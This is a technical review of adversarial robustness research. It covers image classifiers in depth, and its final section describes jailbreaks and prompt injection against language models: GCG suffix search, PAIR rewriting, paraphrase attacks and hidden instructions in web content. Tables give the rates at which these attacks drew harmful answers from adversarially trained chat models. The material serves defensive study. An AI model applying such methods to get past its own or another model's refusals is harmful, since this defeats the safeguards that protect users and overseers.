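Some perturbations contain no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random weights, keep giving the correct answer. Each PGD step lowers the sum

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

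where *f* is the attacked network, *t* is the chosen wrong label and the *fᵢ* are the ten others. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. Ordinary PGD noise made a newly trained network output the same wrong label on 52.1% of images, and Nakkiran's noise did so on 0.8%.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, while one trained on the new kind scored 2.5%. The second network had learned the visible content instead, and on 75.9% of normal images it gave the wrong label that the training set had used for that class.

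Such quirks can arise even when the data have no fragile features. In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. The ResNet-18 memorised the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one epoch.

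Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They thought their account was supported by the fact that networks learn nothing about normal images from perturbations that don't transfer. They also said that networks trained on the harder dataset rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible content. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD only partly support this claim. The faint patterns scored higher than the visible content (33.2% to 27.3%) when the budget limited the perturbation's overall length, but lower (23.7% to 40.4%) when it limited the change to each pixel.

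### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many ordinary PGD perturbations are private quirks. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same method and different random weights, and averaged the four outputs. Their measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

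The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the four networks' average outputs before and after the perturbation. This distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A value near 0 means that the other networks barely respond to the noise, and a value of 1 means that they respond as if the image had been replaced with one from the target class.

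The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "Private" is the share of successful perturbations with a value below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: private | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Adversarially trained: private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
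| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Small budgets mostly limit the attack to exploiting quirks, while larger ones let it change shared features. The cut-off at 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the extremes behave differently. When the team applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to perturbed images, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of the examples built with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

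The 0.2% at 8/255 is compatible with ordinary networks having many quirks. At that budget, Nakkiran found perturbations for nearly every image that hardly ever transferred to other networks, so PGD apparently uses shared features rather than quirks once it can reach them. If a network lost its shared weaknesses, an attack might well exploit its quirks instead.

### What can another network's noise remove?

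Training on noise made for another network can stop a network from relying on a feature that both use. The noise reverses the feature while the label stays the same, so relying on the feature raises the loss. Once the network stops relying on it, any perturbation that works by changing that feature does less harm, whichever network it was made for. This would explain why PubDef resisted many transferred attacks that it had not been trained on.

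A quirk that only one network has doesn't affect other networks' gradients, so noise made for those networks would exploit it only by chance. PGD on the network itself can find the quirk, but it has to be rerun throughout training because each weight update may create new ones. PubDef fails against PGD noise made for it, as one would expect if its quirks remained.

PubDef's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, which doesn't quite fit this explanation, because a network that stopped using many predictive features should become less accurate. PubDef may instead have learned to cancel the noise it trained on while still using the features, as the linear cat classifier did with the second classifier's pattern. After the cat classifier learned to do this, its own worst perturbation still lowered the second classifier's score by 2. If noise computed on PubDef fools ordinary networks, PubDef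 probably still relies on features it shares with them.

Training can also reduce quirks without attacking the inputs. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its *weights* change slightly in the worst direction. At a budget of 1/255, this raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the private share of successful perturbations from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared features harder to change. Changing them took about 3 brightness levels per pixel on average, with or without this method, and about 13 on the adversarially trained network.

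### Do robust networks produce more harmful noise?

A network that resists other networks' noise can still be a good source of noise for attacking them. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) studied 36 architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The transfer test used four small architectures as sources, eight larger ones as targets, and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The averages for clean images were calculated from the published results for each target.

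| Source of the noise | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training still protected the targets against noise from ordinary networks, which lowered their accuracy by 16 points, compared with 45 for ordinary targets. But noise from other adversarially trained networks lowered their accuracy by 51 points. Against ordinary targets, noise from adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy by only six points more than noise from ordinary networks, and this difference disappeared within some families of architectures. For example, noise from an ordinary DenseNet-121 left an ordinary DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy, while noise from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 left it with 12.0%.

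Awad and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels that most affect a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Noise that disrupts the ostrich's shape should affect many networks, especially other robust ones. A few such maps illustrate the idea but don't prove it.

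These results seem to contradict those of Mądry and colleagues, whose ordinary CIFAR-10 network resisted noise from a PGD-trained copy far better than noise from an ordinary copy. Much of the difference probably comes from how much noise was allowed. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for both training and attack, whereas Awad and colleagues trained with 2/255 and attacked with 16/255. Disrupting a robust network's features takes large changes, about 13 levels on average in Crawford and colleagues' tests, so an attack limited to 8 levels often fails.

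Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different limits on perturbation length. They used each one as a source to perturb ImageNet photographs so that other networks would output a chosen wrong label. Against a VGG-16, the noise succeeded on 40.0% of images when the source had ordinary training, 78.8% when its training limit was 0.1, and 62.4% when the limit was 1. Sources with still higher limits did worse. They suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that all ordinary networks share, while a very robust one ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on. Noise from ordinary sources did not transfer to adversarially trained targets, but success against those targets rose substantially with the source's robustness.

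*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found a similar peak, though a lower one, for attacks that accept any wrong label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes a source's loss surface smoother, which helps its noise transfer, but it also makes the source's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. The first effect is stronger when the budget is small, and the second is stronger when it is large.

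One-step training can also make a network a poor source of noise for fooling others. Tramèr and colleagues' one-step-trained Inception v3 produced weak noise because its gradients had become misleading, so an attack on it could miss features it shared with other networks. Awad and colleagues' training method improved each perturbation over four successive updates on the same batch, and their networks show no obvious sign of this problem. Their DenseNet-121's accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 48% at a perturbation size of 1/255 to 8% at 5/255.

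A low success rate for transferred noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for systems that spot faked media. Transfer depended more on shared underlying architecture with one attack and more on shared pretraining and training data with another, so a detector may withstand the noise only because the source was a poor match.

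### When every network has seen too few images

Networks can also share a weakness because their training data contain too little information. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each example has *d* numbers and a label *y* of +1 or −1, with

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

Here θ\* is the average example of the positive class and has length √*d*, *z* is standard Gaussian noise, and σ is at most a constant times *d*^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for 99% accuracy on clean data. The classifier uses the example itself, multiplied by its label, as its weights. For 99% accuracy under perturbations of up to ε per number, the required number of examples *n* satisfies

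$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where *c* and *c′* are constants, for budgets that are neither tiny nor above 1/4.

Suppose that *d* is 10,000, σ is 5, and every entry of θ\* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A classifier built from one cat gives new cats a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never errs. But its weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, and fool the classifier on about half of all cats. Averaging five training examples reduces the noise in the weights, so the same attacker can lower the score by only about 4,900, and the classifier makes almost no errors even under attack.

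The lower limit on *n* applies to every learning algorithm, so with too few examples no choice of noise for adversarial training can help. The proof also shows how an attacker can make transferable noise. The attacker estimates the average cat from the training data, subtracts that estimate from each new cat, and adds it to each new dog. With few examples, the estimate is faint enough to fit within the budget, and this removes everything that any algorithm could learn from the data about how the classes differ. One noise pattern per class therefore harms every classifier trained on those data.

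The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second data model, every input value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust classification too, although a linear classifier without this step needs many more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness, but the same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

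Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra training data can widen the difference in performance between robust and ordinary models.

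## Does the resistance extend to other kinds of perturbation?

An attacker who ignores the limit on perturbations used in training can make larger changes, concentrate them in a few pixels, warp the image, or stick a printed patch on the object. A network that withstands faint noise across the whole image may still fail on any of these.

### Three ways to measure a change

Most budgets limit one of three quantities, called norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δᵢ, they are

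$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the total change to the pixels, the L2 norm is the perturbation's length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. Most of the experiments so far cap the change to each pixel, which limits the L∞ norm.

In a greyscale image with 100 pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L1 norm of 10, an L2 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 for all three. The two perturbations have the same L2 norm, but an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the first, while an L1 budget of 1 allows only the second.

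An L∞ budget of 0.05 lets an attacker lower the linear cat classifier's score by 5, but an L1 budget of 2 lowers it by only 0.2, because every weight has a size of 0.1 and the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on one input. Suppose another classifier uses only one input, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and gives it a weight of 3. The L∞ attack lowers this classifier's score by only 0.15, while the L1 attack flips the input and lowers the score from +3 to −3. Training against L∞ noise favours classifiers whose weights have a small total size, so it can produce one that depends on a few strong inputs and can be fooled by changing them.

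Larger budgets cause trouble simply because they lower the score further. If training halves the sum of the cat classifier's weights while the score stays at +3, an L∞ budget of 0.05 now lowers the score to +0.5, which is still correct, but a budget of 0.1 lowers it to −2. Real networks behave similarly. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost most of its remaining accuracy when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

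Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) note in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that if training covers every perturbation an attacker can use, the worst-case loss in training is an upper limit on the loss the attacker can cause. They call an attacker unforeseen if it can use all the training perturbations and others, in which case the worst-case loss in training is only a lower limit.

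### Attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet categories in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), using one type of attack for each network. They then tested every network against 32 attacks, which comprised five types at varying strengths. Three types used the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The fourth changed the frequency values that JPEG files store, and the fifth, elastic deformation, smoothly shifted pixels to new positions.

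Training on one type of perturbation sometimes reduced resistance to the others. Training on strong elastic deformation generally improved accuracy against it but reduced accuracy against all four other types. Compared with L∞ training, training with an L2 budget gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

The same team added three attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). These cover the image with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, arranged to cause as many errors as possible. To compare attacks of different strengths, they gave each network a score for each attack *A*:

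$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{network's accuracy at strength } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on } A}$$

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained on the attack itself. The table shows some of the results, and its last column averages the scores for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, none of which these networks trained on.

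| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 brightness levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 8 levels, and L2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

L∞ training thus carried over only partly to other attacks. A developer who tested with L∞ noise alone would choose a budget of 16 levels, although 4 levels protected better against the other attacks and reduced clean accuracy much less. Training with an L2 budget of 2,400, which corresponds to changing every number in the image by about 6 levels, did better than training with any L∞ budget. Adding L∞ noise to the L2 training doubled the computation for almost no gain. L2 training helped against every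 attack except fog, and adversarial training also failed to help against random fog.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised the paper and expanded the benchmark to full ImageNet, with eight main attacks. The new attacks overlay wood grain or coloured polygons, shift the colour channels in horizontal bars, or make the image look pixelated. The table shows average accuracy under the eight attacks and accuracy under an L∞ attack of 4/255.

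| Network | Clean | L∞ attack | Eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

The ConvNeXt had no resistance to L∞ noise, yet it withstood the other attacks better than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. It is a newer and much larger network, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. But the network with the best score, 27.7%, wasn't adversarially trained either. It was DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and its clean accuracy was 86.1%.

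### Training on several types at once

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of doing this. For each image, both methods run every attack 𝒜₁ to 𝒜ₙ on the current network. One then minimises the average loss, and the other minimises only the highest:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(\mathcal{A}_i(x)), y\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_i L\big(f(\mathcal{A}_i(x)), y\big)$$

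The maximum matches an attacker who picks the most harmful perturbation type for each image. An average can look acceptable even if one attack nearly always works.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L∞ noise had 71.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks, and one trained only on L1 noise had 66.2% against L1 attacks. If resisting one type did not interfere with resisting the other, a single network could classify about 66.2% of images correctly under both attacks. Training on the worst type reached 61.1%, and training on the average reached 59.4%, compared with only 16.4% for training on L∞ noise alone.

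Tramèr and Boneh proved that some such loss is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. In an illustrative case, each example has one strong feature, which is +1 for most cats and −1 for most dogs. It also has 10,000 weak features, which average +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of a cat's weak features averages 300, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum identifies about 99.9% of cats.

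L∞ noise of 0.06 makes a cat's weak features indistinguishable from a dog's while barely changing the strong feature, and an L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature while barely changing the sum of the weak ones. A typical cat under the L∞ attack and a typical dog under the L1 attack therefore both have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. No classifier can tell them apart, so the average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than answering "cat" every time.

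The trade-off is evidently milder in photographs, since the CIFAR-10 networks came within about five points of the ideal. It was worse on MNIST, where networks trained separately on L1, L2 and L∞ noise each resisted their own kind well, but a network trained on all three classified only about half of the digits correctly under attack. Part of the problem was gradient masking. Like the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, this one learned to ignore pixels below a brightness threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD misses this change, while attacks that don't use gradients find it. Multi-step training can therefore also mask gradients, when the attacks it uses miss changes that cross the threshold.

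An attacker can also combine types of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker part of the L∞ budget and the remaining share of the rotation and shift budget. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both types scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L1 and L∞ noise on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

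### Covering whatever people don't notice

Instead of listing types of perturbation, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that a person would not notice. They measured the difference between two images with a distance called LPIPS. A network processes both images, and the program normalises the outputs of its layers and joins them into one long list, φ(*x*). The distance between the lists replaces the pixel budget in the usual objective:

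$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The network that measures the distance can be a fixed one, such as AlexNet, or the one being trained. To check the measure, the researchers showed people an original image and an altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

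The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-50s. The last column gives the share of images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four, one at random each time | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
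| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training matched or beat training on all four attacks, and took a quarter as long as the average-loss and highest-loss methods. But the AlexNet version had low clean accuracy, and both versions were much weaker against L∞ noise than a network trained for it. On 100 ImageNet categories, with a fifth attack added, perceptual training scored 32.5% under all the attacks together, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

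These attacks may not count as unforeseen. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the others and already includes many of their perturbations. Perceptual training therefore succeeded mostly by covering a wider range of perturbations. The strongest perceptual attack still reduced the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks to 2.1% and 9.8%, so the training didn't make them reliably resistant even within that range.

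### Making the features steadier

Dai and colleagues tried to extend resistance beyond the perturbations used in training. They divide a network into a feature extractor *h*, which turns the image into a list of features, and a final classifier, which turns the features into scores. The variation of the features over a set of perturbed images N(*x*) is

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,\,v \,\in\, N(x)} \big\|h(u) - h(v)\big\|_2\Big]$$

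where *u* and *v* are any two images from that set.

Let S be the set used in training and T the larger set available to the attacker. If the final classifier's scores change by at most σ per unit of change in the features, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the scores, then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

Here L_T and L_S are the expected worst-case losses over T and S. The bound holds because the distance in feature space between any image in T and the original image is at most the variation, and the original image also belongs to S. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.1, the attacker's extra perturbations can add at most 0.2 to the loss.

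The developer doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore penalise variation over S and assume that low variation there limits variation over T. This assumption holds exactly for a linear feature extractor when T is a larger L∞ budget, since doubling the budget doubles the variation. But features that change little under faint noise might still change a lot under a rotation or a patch.

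Kaufmann and colleagues tested both ideas against their own attacks, using 100 ImageNet categories. The best network trained with an L2 or L∞ budget averaged 22.6%. Perceptual training averaged 26.2%, and adding the variation penalty raised that to 29.5%. Both gains were much smaller than the rise from 12.3% to 32.5% in Laidlaw and colleagues' own test, which used different attacks and a different measure.

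Other additions to training also helped on CIFAR-10. Adding PixMix, a data-augmentation method, to L∞ training at 4/255 raised average accuracy under the eight attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training on 50 million generated images gave an average accuracy under attack of 51.5% with L∞ noise and 51.2% with L2 noise. A method that learns what noise to generate for training against several norms reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this last result with a baseline of 21.4%, but they also report 45.8% for L2 training, so the real gain may be small.

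### Learning without knowing the set

All these methods rely on an assumption about what the attacker can do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* what a learner can guarantee without such an assumption. In their theory, the learner has no description of the allowed perturbations but can interact with an attacker.

The most generous version gives the learner a perfect attacker. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the attacker either returns a perturbation that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. If some classifier in the class under consideration withstands every allowed perturbation, a simple procedure works:

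1. Go through the training examples and ask for an attack on each.
2. When an attack succeeds, treat the perturbed example as a mistake and update the classifier.
3. Stop when a complete pass produces no successful attack.

This process ends if the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, whatever examples arrive. The smallest such limit for a class of classifiers is its Littlestone dimension. For example, if the classifier is one of 1,024 thresholds on a single number, a learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range makes at most 10 mistakes. If the threshold can take any value with unlimited precision, there is no limit. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner with a perfect attacker can learn a class robustly, for every perturbation set, exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

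No one has a perfect attacker for large networks, since PGD can miss perturbations. With an imperfect attacker, the theory guarantees only a low error against future attacks by that same attacker, and only if the attacker doesn't change its method. If it does, the learner has to keep monitoring for attacks. In the third version, the learner sees each successful attack afterwards, learns the correct label, and updates the classifier, and the theory limits the total number of successful attacks. Developers can do this when they run the classifier on their own servers and can recognise attacks after they happen.

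In all three versions, the attacker responds to the learner's current classifier. A fixed set of perturbations doesn't, so these guarantees don't cover training on one, nor do they cover ordinary adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues note that no formal result shows that adversarial training generalises even to future PGD attacks, and their own algorithms are not yet practical for networks.

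### Which design choices help?

The broadest recent comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). It took 40 pretrained networks, adapted them to six small image collections, and trained them on L∞ noise of 4/255. It then tested them on 23 kinds of perturbation: four attacks under each of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and 11 common corruptions. Only the four L∞ attacks used the same norm and budget as training.

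Each result below is a published total divided by 30, which gives the average over the six collections and five conditions (clean images, the three norms and corruptions).

| Choice | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating all weights for 50 epochs | 66% |
| Updating only the final layer for 50 epochs | 43% |
| Updating all weights for 5 epochs | 41% |
| Large network (80–90 million weights), 50 epochs | 66% |
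| Medium network (25–30 million), 50 epochs | 55% |
| Small network (5–10 million), 50 epochs | 53% |

The best network was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, given ordinary pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Convolutional networks came first on all six collections, although many researchers now favour transformers. The TRADES loss usually beat plain adversarial training. With one small network, for instance, it raised the average from 43% to 49%.

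Adversarial pretraining helped most when the developer could do little further training. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places both after five epochs and when only the final layer changed. After 50 epochs of updating all the weights, the best of them ranked ninth. Networks that did well under one condition also tended to do well under the others (the average rank correlation was 0.80). On two of the collections, the best network scored above 80% under every condition. But the tests included no adversarial warping, recolouring or patches.

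### Patches

Patches fall outside even the perceptual budget, because people can see them. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested detectors meant to recognise patched images so that a system can reject them. They put ten different patches on photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large image collections. They trained each detector to distinguish clean images from images with one of the patches, then tested it on the other nine.

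On the patch it had trained on, the best detector was right about 99% of the time. It used AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, to classify features from VGG16, an older convolutional network. On new patches, the best detector used a linear classifier on features from a vision transformer, and was right 79.9% of the time on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. With VGG16 features, the same classifier averaged about 71% and 69%, eight or nine points lower.

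The training patch mattered about as much. With the transformer features, average accuracy on the nine new COCO patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which patch the detector was trained on. Common augmentations made little difference. For the best-performing training patch, accuracy on new patches was 85% without augmentation, 86% with random image transformations and 83% with parts of the training images blanked out. Adding random noise during training didn't help either.

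These patches were also fixed in advance, and their makers had optimised them only to fool three ordinary classifiers. An attacker who knew about the detector could design a patch to evade it too, so the 77–80% probably overstates how well the detector would do against such an attacker.

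## Do language models learn resistance in the same way?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can often get past the refusal by rewording a request or adding text to it, which is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers use adversarial training against both by adding attacked prompts to the training data and teaching the model to respond safely. The results resemble those for images in most respects, but attacks on text take more computation to find, and there is no natural budget limiting how much an attacker can change.

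### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD works on images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but an attacker changing text can only swap one token for another. A common attack appends a suffix of chosen tokens to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

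GCG, the standard suffix attack, uses the gradient to pick promising swaps, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,570 passes through the model for one such attack. Ten steps of PGD on inputs that can change smoothly take 20 passes.

Norms also do not measure changes in meaning. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. Researchers therefore define the allowed attacks by their form, such as all 20-token suffixes or all paraphrases of a request.

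The correct output is different too. A classifier should give a perturbed image its original label, but a language model should refuse a harmful request with or without an attack. A typical training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a refusal, and δ is an attack chosen to make the harmful answer ŷ likely. Training raises the probability of the refusal, lowers that of the harmful answer, and raises that of good answers *y_u* to ordinary requests *x_u*. Without the term for ordinary requests, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything, much as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks gave the same digit for every image.

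### Where the training attacks come from

The simplest source of training data is a fixed collection of attack prompts, each paired with a safe answer. *MixAT* (2025) tests one version, PAP-AT, which uses harmful requests that another language model paraphrased using 40 set strategies.

Developers can also recompute the attacks as the model changes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with text classifiers such as spam filters:

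1. Run GCG against the current model on a random sample of training texts, and add the 200 attacked texts to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from unattacked texts.
3. Train the model on these examples, then start the next round.

R2D2, a 2024 adversarial training method for chat models, keeps old attack suffixes in a pool, as in fictitious play. It reduces computation by reusing these suffixes and improving them only every few updates. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one batch of R2D2, compared with 3.2 seconds for their own method, CAT.

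CAT perturbs the request's embeddings instead of searching through tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model first converts each token into, and these numbers can change smoothly. CAT takes ten gradient steps to find changes that make the harmful answer more likely, then updates the weights. Each token's embedding can change by at most 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. Most perturbed embeddings match no real token, so nobody could type them.

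Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which the attack first searches for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely. Training then adjusts the weights to reverse both effects while the perturbation stays in place.

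MixAT combines paraphrases with embedding perturbations. If R(*x*) is the set of paraphrases of a request, its training attacks come from

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

About half of the batches start from paraphrases and the rest from the plain requests. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on unperturbed paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in others.

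### Attacks left out of training

*MixAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, using 40 harmful requests. The table shows how often each attack obtained a harmful answer. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. The "any attack" column counts a request if the plain version or any of six attacks succeeded.

| Training attacks | Harmless requests answered | Paraphrases | GCG suffixes | PAIR | Any attack |
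|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrases (PAP-AT) | 94.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| Renewed suffixes (R2D2) | 33.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Hidden states (LAT) | 38.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings, separately (DualAT) | 47.2% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
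| Paraphrases and embeddings, combined (MixAT) | 74.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 56.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

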